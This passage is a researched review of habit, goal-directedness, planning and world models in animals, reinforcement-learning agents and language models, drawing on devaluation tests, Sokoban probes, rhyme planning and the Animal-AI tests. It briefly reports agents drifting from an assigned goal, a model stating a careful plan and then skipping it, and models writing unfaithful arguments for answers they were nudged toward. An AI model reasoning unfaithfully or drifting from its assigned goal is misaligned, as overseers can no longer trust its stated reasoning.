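where r is the worth of what the press has just brought and k is the learning rate. A model-based learner stores what the action leads to and calculates its value when it has to choose:

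Q(press) = Σ P(o | press) × U(o)

Here P(o | press) is the probability that pressing produces outcome o, U(o) is the current value of that outcome, and the sum runs over the possible outcomes.

Suppose a lever always delivers a pellet worth 1, and the only alternative is grooming, worth 0.1. After long training, both learners value pressing at 1. Each then eats a pellet away from the lever and falls ill, and the pellet's worth falls to 0. The model-free learner updates Q(press) only when it presses, so Q(press) is still 1 and it presses on the next trial. The model-based learner calculates the value of pressing as 1 × 0 = 0, which is less than 0.1, so it grooms.

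The experimenter has to withhold the food during the test so that any difference between the two groups comes from knowledge of the outcome. With k at 0.2, a model-free learner's value for pressing falls to 0.8 after one unrewarded press, 0.64 after two, and below 0.1 after eleven, whether its pellets are now worthless or still worth 1, because it gets none in either case. If the lever did deliver pellets, the value would fall to 0.8 after one press for the learner with worthless pellets and stay at 1 for the other, so the groups would separate even though neither knew what the lever produced.

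Nathaniel Daw and colleagues proposed in 2005 that the brain has both kinds of learner and relies on whichever estimate is more certain. *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) explains how this would account for the effect of overtraining. Stored values take time to become reliable. In the example, three rewarded presses raise a new value only to 0.49, although a model-based learner could already have noticed that the lever gives pellets. After long training, the stored value is accurate and much quicker to use.

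Researchers have found planning inside an agent trained by a model-free method, which suggests that not every model-free network behaves like an overtrained rat.

### An intermediate case

Menezes and colleagues reproduced latent learning with a simulated agent that stored predictions of its future visits. This method, an example of the successor representation, is neither model-free nor fully model-based. Such an agent would pass Adams and Dickinson's test because it multiplies those predictions by the current rewards, so if the pellet's worth drops to 0, the value of pressing does too. It could do this without representing the individual steps between pressing and the pellet, since it stores only total predicted visits.

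*The successor representation in human reinforcement learning* (Momennejad, Russek and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment with people that can distinguish this kind of learner from a model-based one. Participants first saw two sequences of pictures, 1 → 3 → 5, which ended with $10, and 2 → 4 → 6, which ended with $1. They then saw only the later parts of the sequences, with one of two changes. In one condition the rewards had swapped, so that 5 paid $1 and 6 paid $10. In the other, 5 still paid $10, but the routes had swapped, so that 3 led to 6 and 4 led to 5. Finally, they chose whether to start from 1 or 2, and the right answer in both conditions was 2.

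A model-free learner hasn't seen pictures 1 and 2 again, so it keeps their old values and chooses 1 both times. A model-based learner follows each route to its new outcome and chooses 2 both times. A learner with the successor representation has stored that 1 leads to 5 and 2 leads to 6. When the rewards swap, it multiplies these predictions by the new amounts, gets $1 for picture 1 and $10 for picture 2, and correctly chooses 2. When the routes swap, it still predicts that 1 leads to 5, which still pays $10, so it wrongly chooses 1.

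| Learner | Rewards swapped | Routes swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Model-free | Wrong | Wrong |
| Successor representation | Right | Wrong |
| Model-based | Right | Right |

The participants adapted to both changes, but did significantly better when only the rewards had swapped. According to Carvalho and colleagues, this pattern suggests that people combine model-based learning with stored predictions. But people might simply learn new rewards faster than new routes, so the researchers designed another version of the task to rule this out. In that version, the participants' choices determined which pictures they saw, so they rarely visited the ones with low rewards. If one of those pictures suddenly became valuable, a learner relying on a record of past visits would tend to overlook it, even though only a reward had changed.

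Classic devaluation experiments change only the value of the outcome, so an animal that passes one must have learned more than stimulus-response links. Passing doesn't prove that the animal thinks through the steps leading to the outcome.

### How to devalue an outcome for an AI agent

*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) describes how researchers could run the test on a language-model agent. They would reward the agent for certain responses to certain cues, training one copy briefly and an identical copy at length. They would then devalue one outcome in one of two ways. They could silently cut its reward to zero during a separate phase, or they could inform the agent that the outcome no longer had any value. The test itself would give no feedback, which for a language model also means keeping results out of its input.

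Schulz and Scheuber are interested in compulsions, which lead people to repeat an action despite its unwanted consequences. Patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder more often keep responding for outcomes that an experimenter has told them are worthless. They might have a poor record of which response earns which outcome, or the link from cue to response might be too strong. An agent with the first problem would ignore devaluation after either brief or long training, whereas an agent with the second would ignore it only after long training, and disabling the link would cure it. Researchers would first have to find the link, though, and Schulz and Scheuber acknowledge that the parts of current networks are usually too entangled for that.

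Schulz and Scheuber describe the devaluation test as "a design that has not been run". They did check an earlier experiment in which GPT-4 gave more anxious answers to a questionnaire after reading about a traumatic event, and less anxious ones after a relaxation text. They asked models from other companies to predict how a person would score after reading the same texts, and the models predicted both the direction and the size of the changes. GPT-4 could therefore have produced its answers by continuing the text as human writing usually continues, without being in any state resembling anxiety.

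They also reviewed 43 studies that applied psychiatric terms to machines or induced comparable states in them. Three compared rival theories of a human condition, without a conclusive result. None of the studies of machines trained on text tested whether the machine was just extrapolating from that text. The same problem could affect a devaluation test, because language models have been trained on accounts of habits that describe people who carry on after long practice.

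### Language-model agents and their goals

Other researchers have tested the goal-directedness of language-model agents more loosely, without devaluing anything. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define it as the extent to which a model uses the abilities it has in pursuit of a goal someone has given it. Their measure is

GD = (actual score − random score) / (achievable score − random score)

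They estimate the achievable score from how well the model does on each part of the task separately. In a hypothetical example, random choices build a tower of 15 centimetres on average, the model's measured abilities should allow 18, and it builds 17. It has gained 2 of the 3 centimetres possible over random choice, so its goal-directedness is 2/3. A model with weak abilities can therefore score 1 if it performs as well as those abilities allow.

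The tasks used three to five simulated blocks, and the models had to build either the tallest possible tower from two of them or two towers of nearly equal height. In some tasks the models weren't given the heights, and each measurement contained a random error, so measuring a block several times gave a more accurate estimate. The researchers ran eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 30 times on each task with each number of blocks. All of them took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task, and most built worse towers than they could have. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then went ahead after measuring each once. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities.

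The researchers also told Gemini 2.0 Flash either to "really go for it" or that its answer didn't matter. It did better when encouraged and worse when discouraged, though encouragement didn't bring it up to its full ability. This is a little like devaluation, since the model made less effort when the result had less value. But telling a model that its answer doesn't matter practically invites it to do a bad job, so it may have been following a hint about how to behave. Low scores on this measure also don't show that a model lacks goals, since companies may train models to finish promptly, which would conflict with measuring a block ten times.

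A closer parallel to overtraining comes from Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*. They put agents in charge of a simulated investment fund whose overall goal was to minimise carbon emissions. The instructions told each agent to pursue profit first, then return to the original goal once the fund reached a certain size, which the agent had to notice for itself. The profit phase lasted up to 64 rounds of trading, and the researchers then examined the next ten rounds.

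If an agent tends to continue an action that is repeated in its input, it should seek profit more after a longer profit phase. This happened, but the size of the effect differed greatly between models. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially from its goal after only 16 rounds. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never invested against its goal in 240 runs, and even after 64 rounds it only occasionally failed to sell enough of its old stocks. Arike and colleagues warned that their test was already too easy for a model like Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and both models are now more than two years old.

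They also investigated why the agents drifted. Replacing the whole profit phase with one repeated token, at the same length, removed most of the drift, so distance from the original instructions was not the main cause. When they instead replaced each of the agent's past actions with random text, the agents behaved worse as the number of these meaningless examples grew. This suggests that the agents were copying the pattern of their earlier behaviour, although most of the correlations were not statistically significant. The copying resembles a habit in that it grows with repetition and ignores the current goal. Unlike a rat's habit, it formed without any change to the network's parameters and seems to have needed only repetition, not reward.

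In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the open model GPT-OSS-20B navigate mazes drawn in text to reach a goal square. The mazes were 7 to 15 squares across, and the model made more mistakes in those that were larger or had more walls. Rotating or mirroring a maze did not significantly affect its performance, which suggests that it had not just memorised moves for particular layouts.

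When a locked door blocked the way through a maze, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still picked it up in 17 of 100 runs, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. In mazes with two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, the model collected the key in about two-thirds of runs.

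The agent's attraction to the useless key looks like a habit, presumably acquired in the model's training, where keys usually open something. But the attraction was weak, since 97 per cent of the moves in the maze without a door were optimal and nearly every run reached the goal. It also isn't a case of devaluation, because the key had not brought the agent any reward earlier in the experiment.

### Only responding to words?

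If someone runs Schulz and Scheuber's test and the agent stops working for an outcome after reading that it is worthless, a critic could say that the message is just another stimulus and that stopping is the response training has attached to it. But people are tested the same way. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues told their students that a reward had become a loss, and nobody concluded that the ones who stopped were only reacting to words.

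The reply is fair, but equal treatment could also mean that instructed people prove less than researchers assume. De Wit and colleagues worried that devaluing something by instruction is so abstract that it may itself make people think about their goals. Telling people something can also have different effects from letting them experience it. Schulz and Scheuber describe an experiment by Olsson and Phelps in which some people received a shock after seeing a certain face, while others only heard that a shock would follow it. Both groups showed fear when they could see the face clearly. When it appeared too briefly for them to see it consciously, only those who had actually had the shocks still reacted. (So did a third group, who had watched someone else get them.)

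A better answer to the critic uses a message that doesn't mention the agent's actions. An agent might learn from experience that one lever earns coins and another earns gems, and then read that coins are now worthless. If it had only a direct link from such messages to stopping, it would stop pressing both levers, or whichever it happened to be pressing. If it stops pressing only the lever that earns coins, it has combined the message with what it had learned about the levers, and so has done more than react to words, as a person would have in the same situation.

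By this standard, the investment experiment is only partly convincing. The agents had explicit instructions to sell high-emission stocks once they returned to the original goal, so a link from words to action might explain the selling. The new purchases are stronger evidence, because the agents had to work out which stocks now served the goal.

The critic might then say that a language model has read many stories about people who stop working for worthless things, and is just predicting what such a person would do. This is a serious objection to the claim that the model shares a human mental process, which is the claim Schulz and Scheuber want to test. It doesn't show that the model has learned only stimulus-response links, because to predict correctly the model would still have to work out which lever leads to the worthless outcome. A devaluation test can't tell us whether the model wants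 coins or gems in any sense.

Setting the reward to zero without telling the agent would avoid the argument about words. The agent would have to discover away from the levers that the coins had lost their value, and then press the right lever less at the next opportunity. Rats can take only this version of the test, so it would also allow the most direct comparison with them.

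## Planning and world models inside networks

An animal can pass a devaluation test just by knowing what its action leads to. Planning also involves comparing different courses of action. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) set three conditions for planning: the agent must form plans, meaning sequences of possible future actions, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and use them to guide what it does. Neuroscientists define planning in much the same way.

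Some programs meet these conditions by design. AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess and Go player, has the rules of the game built in and tries out moves using a search procedure written by its programmers. Its successor, MuZero, learns a model of the game, but its search procedure is still handwritten. Both programs plan, though a critic can credit the programmers for this, as Rohrer did with the game-playing programs of 2016. A network with no search procedure and no separate model would be a better test of whether networks can learn to plan.

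Arthur Guez and colleagues at DeepMind built such a network in 2019 and trained it by model-free reinforcement learning. It seemed to plan, since networks of this type outperform MuZero at the puzzle game Sokoban and solve more levels when given extra time before their first move. But a large stock of learned rules of thumb might produce the same behaviour, so Bush and colleagues trained a network of this type and looked inside it.

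### A Sokoban player

Sokoban is played on an 8-by-8 board with walls, four boxes and four targets. The player has to push every box onto a target and can't pull, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The agent gained 1 point for each box it pushed onto a target and 10 more for finishing the level, and lost 0.01 points for each move. After 250 million moves of training, it solved 97.3 per cent of levels it had never seen.

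The network has three layers, each holding 32 numbers for every square of the board. It is recurrent, meaning these numbers carry over from one move to the next. The network updates them three times before each move.

The researchers used linear probes to test whether the network's activity contained a plan. A linear probe is a simple classifier that tries to read a particular fact from weighted sums of a network's activity. For each square, one set of probes had to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and another the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either answer could also be "never". The researchers got the correct answers by letting the agent finish the level.

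"Never" is right for most squares, so a probe could score well on simple accuracy by always choosing it. The researchers therefore used the F1 score, which combines how often the probe is right when it gives a certain answer with the share of true cases it finds. They averaged this score over the five answers, with 1 being perfect. Probes on the middle layer scored about 0.93 for pushes and 0.86 for the agent's own steps. Probes given only the contents of the square scored about 0.25 and 0.23.

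This comparison exaggerates the network's advantage, because one square of a board reveals very little. A fairer comparison gives both kinds of probe a patch of 3 by 3 squares. For pushes, the probes then scored about 0.52 from the board and 0.95 from the network's activity, so the network had clearly computed something about its future that was not obvious from the board.

The plan looks more like arrows drawn on the floor than a list of moves. Probes on the network's activations predicted the agent's move two, three or ten steps ahead only slightly better than probes given the board. The arrows usually form routes, but where there are several routes, they don't show which one the agent will take first.

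### How the plans form and change

Bush and colleagues used the probes to watch plans develop during the first few moves of a level. Some routes grew forward from a box, square by square, while others grew backward from a target until the two ends met. The network could extend several routes at once, which standard search programs usually can't do.

The plans also changed. In one level, the first plan was to push a box down a corridor by the shortest route, which would have blocked the corridor and cut the agent off from another box. A few internal updates later, the plan was to take the box the long way round. In another level, the initial plan was to push two boxes to the same target, the only one the upper box could reach. The network then redirected the lower box.

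These revisions are the main evidence that the agent evaluates its plans, but they are weaker than the other evidence. The researchers designed the levels to make plans easy to see, selected examples, and inferred from the changes that the network had detected a problem.

In a more systematic test, the researchers made the agent stand still for the first five moves of 1,000 levels, which allowed 15 internal updates while the board stayed the same. During the pause, the plan became a steadily better match for what the agent later did. This might only mean that the agent was settling on its actions, but it also solved more levels of medium and high difficulty after the pause. This benefit appeared at about the same stage of training as the readable plans.

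### Altering the plan

A probe can find information that a network never uses, so the researchers also changed the plan directly. They built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long route. They added the pattern that the probe had learned for "never" to the network's activity at squares on the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. An intervention succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random patterns of similar strength.

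| Percentage of successful interventions | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own path, probe's patterns | 94.6 | 90.1 | 98.8 |
| Agent's own path, random patterns | 33.7 | 29.8 | 27.8 |
| Path of a box, probe's patterns | 56.2 | 72.7 | 80.6 |
| Path of a box, random patterns | 31.5 | 30.9 | 4.1 |

The random patterns worked surprisingly often in some cases, perhaps because any disturbance on the short route can divert the agent from it. The third-layer result for boxes is the most convincing, since random patterns hardly ever worked there. The probes also showed that the agent's plan changed after the interventions, and the agent then carried out the new plan. So the agent forms plans that guide its behaviour.

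### Are the plans just elaborate reflexes?

A sceptic could say that the agent has merely learned elaborate reflexes, since its training only strengthened and weakened connections, and every internal update applies the same fixed weights.

But the plan improved while the agent stood still and the stimulus stayed the same. In the interventions, the agent behaved differently on the same board. In both cases, its behaviour depended on something it had constructed between seeing the board and moving, rather than on a direct link between the two.

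Unlike a stimulus-response link, a Sokoban network also contains information about outcomes. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) partly explains how a similar network plans. Each of the network's "path channels" stands for a direction, and strong activity at a square means that a box there will move in that direction. The connections between channels encode how each action changes a position. They extend routes forward from boxes and backward from the goal. The network can also backtrack. Obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a route and erase its last few steps so that another route can replace it.

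The sceptic is right that each step is simple, but so is each step of a handwritten search program. Together, the network's steps form a procedure that uses the consequences of actions to find a route. The network also erases blocked routes, which supports the claim that such networks evaluate plans, although this is a narrow kind of evaluation. It shows that the network can reject a route that won't work, but gives less evidence about how the network chooses between two routes that would both work.

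### From one game to a new world

A harder objection to answer is that planning in one game after 250 million moves shows little about planning in a new world. The agent did cope with some unfamiliar levels. It formed plans when there were five or six boxes, and it changed its plan when a new wall blocked a route. It also planned in levels with no player on the board, though in some of these it later lost the plan. But all these levels followed the rules of Sokoban. If the agent could suddenly pull boxes, the network's connections would encode the wrong consequences, and it would presumably need a lot more training.

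Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a network with a different design and in a small version of Pac-Man. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether a general-purpose agent can learn to plan in any environment.

In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) studied model-free agents in a richer setting, ForageWorld. Each arena is 96 by 96 squares, and the agent sees only a 9 by 11 window. It has to find food and water, sleep and avoid predators. It eats cows, which wander and run out locally, so it must leave a patch and come back later. It earns reward for keeping its health, food, water and energy above half. The researchers tested the agents in arenas they had never seen, with their parameters fixed.

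The agents first explored in widening loops around their starting point, rather like ants and bees searching for their nest. Later they returned directly to patches they had found, preferring those where they had eaten less and avoiding those where they had met more predators. Replacing the recurrent network with one that kept no activity from step to step made performance much worse, so the agents needed memory.

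Each new arena had a new layout but familiar rules, like a new maze for Tolman's rats. The results show that a model-free agent can learn a new place during inference and use what it has learned. They are weaker evidence of planning, because an agent might remember a good patch and head for it without considering what would happen on the way. Some agents also had extra training in predicting their position relative to the starting point, and agents without it did worse in large arenas.

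### A rhyme chosen in advance

Writing one token at a time doesn't rule out planning by a language model, since people also speak one word at a time. Rhyme is a convenient way to test for planning. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) contrasts two ways a model can write the second line of a rhyming couplet. The model can improvise, adding words one by one and looking for a rhyme at the end, or it can choose the rhyme first and write a line that leads up to it.

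In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model for its time, sometimes plans a rhyme before writing the line that ends with it. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They used a second network to break the model's activity down into features, patterns that each correspond to something recognisable, such as a particular word. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

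When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote that his hunger "was a powerful habit". The words before the rhyme changed too, because "like a" leads naturally to "rabbit" but not to "habit". They also added a feature for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 poems, and the next line ended with that word in 70 per cent of them. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, so the model may not always plan, or their method may have missed some plans.

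### How widespread is this?

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, looked for the same ability in 23 open models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. They measured the average difference in a model's activity between first lines with one rhyme and first lines with another, then added this difference at a single token while the model wrote a couplet. After a first line ending in "wing", for example, the model normally continued "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When pushed towards rhymes in "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The method worked in nearly all the models, and Maar and colleagues concluded that implicit planning is universal from a billion parameters upwards.

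That conclusion may be too strong. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, also studied couplets, in models from three families with up to 70 billion parameters. Probes could detect information about the coming rhyme at the line break, and this became easier in all three families as the models grew. When Ma and Rui replaced the activity at the line break with activity from a couplet with another rhyme, Gemma-3-27B switched to that rhyme 63 per cent of the time at the most effective layer. The replacement had almost no effect in any other model, although changing the activity at the last word of the first line did change the rhyme in the largest models of the other two families.

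This makes Maar and colleagues' result less impressive, because they counted a change at either position. A change at the last word may only alter the sound that the model retrieves when it needs a rhyme. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) found that Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters usually work this way. They begin the second line with little preparation. Near its end, they detect that the line is about to finish and retrieve the sound from the end of the first line.

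Hanna and Ameisen distinguish forward planning from backward planning. A model plans forward if an internal representation of a later word causes it to produce that word. It plans backward if the same representation also causes it to write a suitable lead-up. When they changed the models' internal representation of the rhyme, the larger models often produced the new rhyme, which showed forward planning. But the words before it led to the new rhyme no better than the original words had, so there was little evidence of backward planning.

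Both parts did appear in a much simpler task. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the model has to write "an" if the word after it will be "accountant". The smallest models always wrote "a", and only the model with 14 billion parameters reliably got "an" right. Features for "accountant" were active before the model wrote the article, and suppressing them made "an" less likely. The plan extends only one word past the article, but the planned noun determines which article the model writes.

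Hanna and Ameisen conclude that such models learn to plan piecemeal, in cases where it reduces the loss enough, rather than through a single mechanism. They suggest that ordinary next-token training does little to encourage planning. If the model fails to predict "an", the training text supplies it anyway, and the model continues from the correct text. In reinforcement learning, a model has to continue from its own mistakes, so planning may help it more. This is plausible, but their experiments didn't test it.

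### Do language models evaluate their options?

The rhyming results don't show that a model compares plans by their consequences. Claude 3.5 Haiku had both "rabbit" and "habit" available, but it might have chosen the word with the stronger association without predicting how either line would turn out.

*From Candidate Tokens to Final Outcomes* (2026) addresses the question more directly. It studies reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. At various points in a solution, the researchers took several plausible next tokens and measured how often each one eventually led to success. Linear probes on the model's activity could then predict which tokens were more likely to succeed, including tokens the model had not chosen.

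A model that evaluates its options would need this kind of information, but a model-free learner has it too. The probes therefore can't distinguish a model that predicts the consequences of its moves from one that has learned which moves usually succeed.

*Before the Choice* (2026) makes a similar point about work by Muhammed Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, who found that language models retain information about correct continuations they don't use. A probe may detect these continuations in a model's activity because the model has just worked out where they lead, because it has stored general facts about how the situation is laid out, or because the probe itself has learned to reconstruct the answer. All three may be true at once.

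Reasoning models can also plan in writing. They can propose an approach, detect that it fails and try another, and the written steps affect what they do next. Bush and colleagues compare the Sokoban agent's revisions to this kind of self-correction in DeepSeek-R1, a model trained mainly by reinforcement learning. A model that writes 1,000 tokens before it answers also has 1,000 times as long to compute as it has for a single token. This answers an argument that Maar and colleagues quote from sceptics, that a system which spends a constant time on each token can't be reasoning in any principled way.

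However, the written steps aren't always an accurate record of how a model reached its answer. Maar and colleagues cite experiments in which models nudged towards a wrong answer wrote arguments for it. They point out that this is a sort of planning, since the model must have had the answer before it wrote the steps. Even so, the text alone isn't enough evidence about evaluation.

### What counts as a world model

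An agent needs some knowledge of how its world works to predict the consequences of a plan. People disagree about whether language models have world models partly because they use the term differently. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) gives a definition that researchers can test.

Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner. Let w be the actual state of the living room and α(w) the camera image of it. The first part of the network, f₁, turns the image into internal activity. The network contains a world model if there is a simple function g, such as a weighted sum, for which

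g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w)

where φ(w) is a simplified description of the room, such as the robot's position on a floor plan. In other words, a simple reading of the network's activity gives the same answer as measuring the room. In practice the match only has to be close. The function g must be simple because a complicated one could work out the position for itself, and the credit would then belong to g.

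Li and colleagues add further requirements to exclude trivial cases. A world model is "learned" only if an equally simple function couldn't read the same description directly from the input. It is "emergent" only if a simple function couldn't read it from the output either, since otherwise the task would have required the network to represent it. It is "causal" if it affects what the network does, which researchers can check by altering the world model. A world model that works only for certain inputs is "local".

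The definition concerns a network's internal workings, so perfect performance isn't enough to meet it. A lookup table could predict every position in noughts and crosses, but Li and colleagues wouldn't call it a model of the game.

The definition is weak in one respect, because it requires a network to represent the present state of the world but not to predict how an action would change it. Planning requires both abilities, as does the kind of world model that LeCun wants to build. Li and colleagues leave prediction for later work, so a network that meets their definition may be unable to work out what happens next.

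### Maps that work and maps that don't

The best-known evidence for learned world models comes from a network that Kenneth Li and others trained in 2022 to predict legal next moves in the board game Othello. Its training data contained only lists of moves, but the researchers could use probes to recover the position of the pieces from its activity. When they altered this internal representation of the board, the network's predictions changed to fit the altered position. Neel Nanda and colleagues later showed that even linear probes could recover the position.

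There is similar but more limited evidence for language models. In 2021 Belinda Li and colleagues further trained a language model on English descriptions of actions in a small, restricted world. The model's activity then contained information about the state those actions produced. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg call this a local world model, because nothing suggests that it helps with texts about anything else. They speculate that general-purpose systems may have only local world models.

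Another popular example may not meet the "learned" requirement. In 2023 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found that linear probes could read the locations of places from language models' activity. But texts tend to mention neighbouring places together, so counts of which words occur near each other already contain a rough map of the world. The models may simply have passed on that map.

Interventions give firmer evidence that a language model uses facts missing from its input. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". A representation of Texas became active, and the model answered "Austin". When they replaced that representation with one of California, the model answered "Sacramento". A more direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin was also active, so the model used both an intermediate fact and a stored association.

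The Othello network is similarly mixed. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg note that closer study found it relying on many brittle rules of thumb as well as its internal board. They take this to mean that a world model may explain only part of what a network does. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, also has sections on the evidence for and against world models in language models.

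A network can also predict well with a map that makes no sense. In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in New York. Given a start and a destination, the networks nearly always produced a valid route. But when two different routes led to the same junction, the networks often failed to treat them as ending in the same place, where the same turns should be possible next. The street map that the researchers reconstructed from the networks' answers contained streets that don't exist, some of them passing over others.

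The errors hardly mattered on ordinary rides, but when the researchers forced detours, networks trained on the shortest routes often failed to reach the destination. Networks trained on random routes had more accurate maps and did better, probably because their training routes included wrong turns and the streets beyond them. The result shows that accurate predictions on familiar routes are poor evidence that a network's map is good enough to plan a new one. It doesn't show how coherent the maps in a large language model are, because these networks were small and had learned only from directions.

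## Objects, space and memory: tests built for animals and given to machines

Probes can find a map inside a network, but they can't show whether the network would use it to find its way around a room. Animals can't answer questions, so psychologists have spent more than a century devising practical tests of what animals know about objects and places. An experimenter puts food where an animal can reach it only by using a certain ability, then watches what the animal does. Since 2019, researchers have given many of these tests to machines.

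### How the animal tests work

Object permanence means treating an object as still there when it is out of sight. Cinzia Chiandetti and Giorgio Vallortigara tested it in 2011 with chicks a few days old. A chick becomes attached to an object it sees early in life and follows it. When the object disappears, the chick can search behind either of two screens. If one screen is too small to hide the object and the chick goes to the other, it has kept some information about the object, including its size. With infants, apes and parrots, experimenters often hide a reward in a cup instead.

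In a detour test, food lies behind a barrier, so the animal has to move away from the food to get it. One version puts the food inside a transparent tube that is open only at the ends. An animal guided only by a strong link between seeing food and approaching it will bump into the side of the tube.

The usual test of spatial memory is the radial maze, in which several arms lead out from a centre. The experimenter hides food at the ends and masks its smell. An animal that returns to an arm it has emptied finds nothing. It can avoid this by remembering where it has been or by following a fixed rule, such as always taking the next arm on the left. Roger Hughes and Christine Blight reported in 1999 that two species of shore fish use both methods.

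Köhler's experiment with boxes and bananas tested tool use, as does the trap tube, where food falls into a trap if the animal pushes it the wrong way. In string-pulling tests, only some strings bring the food closer.

Crosby, Beyret and colleagues (2020), in *The Animal-AI Testbed and Competition*, describe the usual precautions in animal tests. Experimenters remove smells and other clues, test the same ability with different apparatus, and often count only an animal's first attempt. They still assume that the animal can move, can perceive the apparatus and wants the food, but they can't assume the same about a machine.

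### The Animal-AI Olympics

Crosby's team built a simulated laboratory called Animal-AI, a square arena 40 times as wide as the agent, with walls, ramps, tunnels and boxes. The agent sees pixels from its own position and can move forwards, move backwards or turn. Green and yellow balls are food and earn points, while red balls and red patches of floor end the test. The agent also loses points over time. *The Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Slater and colleagues, 2023) compares this to withholding food from laboratory animals so that they hurry to find some.

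The 300 tests are divided into ten levels, and each test has three slightly different versions. In 2019, 60 teams spent four months training agents for a competition on them. The teams could practise with all the objects used in the tests but never saw the tests themselves. Most used deep reinforcement learning. The winner, Denys Makoviichuk, trained a recurrent network in hand-designed arenas and gave it a small extra reward for gaining height, which taught it to look for ramps.

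For comparison, the organisers wrote a simple program that turned towards the colours of food and away from red. It was close to a pure stimulus-response agent, although its links were programmed rather than learned. Its scores show which tests require more than such links.

| Percentage of tests passed | Hand-written program | Best entrant on these tests |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two visible arms | 72.5 | 88.4 |
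| Radial mazes | 7.4 | 51.9 |
| Detours | 0 | 31.1 |
| Working out where unseen food must be | 0 | 25.9 |
| Object permanence | 0 | 25.6 |
| Choosing the larger number | 41.1 | 50.0 |
| Support and gravity | 40.7 | 44.4 |
| Tool use | 0.8 | 9.5 |

Approaching visible food was no use in the detour and object-permanence tests. The best entrants passed between a quarter and a third of these tests, so they had learned to do more than approach food, though they did not do it reliably. The number and gravity tests measured those abilities poorly, because the simple program passed about two-fifths of them without counting anything or predicting a fall. Many entrants did worse than the program on the gravity tests because they had trained mostly with food on the ground and did not recognise it in the upper half of their view.

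In *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment*, Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues (2022) had children aged 6 to 10 play 40 of the tests, four from each level, as an online game. They compared 52 children with 30 of the competition's agents. On average, the children earned 61 per cent of the possible points and the agents 34 per cent. The last column below gives the chance that a randomly chosen agent would outscore a randomly chosen child. Ties count as half, so equal groups would get 50 per cent.

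| Level | What it tests | Chance that the agent outscores the child (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reaching food in an open arena | 35 |
| 2 | Choosing the better of several visible rewards | 43 |
| 3 | Getting round walls, ramps and other obstacles | 3 |
| 4 | Reaching food without touching dangerous areas | 17 |
| 5 | Working out where food must be, or knocking it off a ledge | 13 |
| 6 | Earlier tests in new colours | 10 |
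| 7 | Earlier tests with the lights going out | 19 |
| 8 | Finding food that has passed out of sight | 5 |
| 9 | Choosing the larger number of rewards | 14 |
| 10 | Using objects as tools | 25 |

The difference between the children and the agents was significant in every level except the first two. The agents came fairly close on tool use because the children did badly there too. Ten-year-olds did no better overall than six-year-olds, but children who often played games with a joystick tended to do better, so the arena partly measured skill at video games.

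The agents' mistakes suggest that many had learned shortcuts. They did much worse at simply walking up to food when the room had unfamiliar colours. The competition's winner got round a Y-shaped barrier when the food was inside the Y, but not when the agent was inside and the food was at the point. Yet the two best agents passed radial mazes with four and six arms, on which the average child's result was borderline. They also beat the average child in two tests where the lights went out, when an agent that responded only to what it could currently see would have had no information to guide it.

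*The Animal-AI Environment* also reports on Dreamer-v3, an agent that learns a model of its surroundings and uses it to improve its behaviour. Dreamer-v3 trained on versions of the tests themselves, which no 2019 entrant could do, but it would have placed only 25th in that competition. A standard model-free agent with the same training would have come 61st, one place below an agent that moved at random. Both trained for 25 million steps, compared with 70 million for the 2019 winner, so their low scores may be due more to the amount and order of training than to the type of agent.

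### Language models in the arena

In *A Little Less Conversation, A Little More Action, Please*, Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024) gave the same 40 tests to three language models that accept images, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They compared the models with 59 children, including seven whom the earlier analysis had left out for failing too many of the easiest tests.

The models had no training in the arena, but their instructions described the objects and gave tips on steering. A model received a still image and wrote a short script, such as a command to turn 90 degrees. It received the next image only after the script finished, and it could send at most 30 scripts per test. Each model took every test three times.

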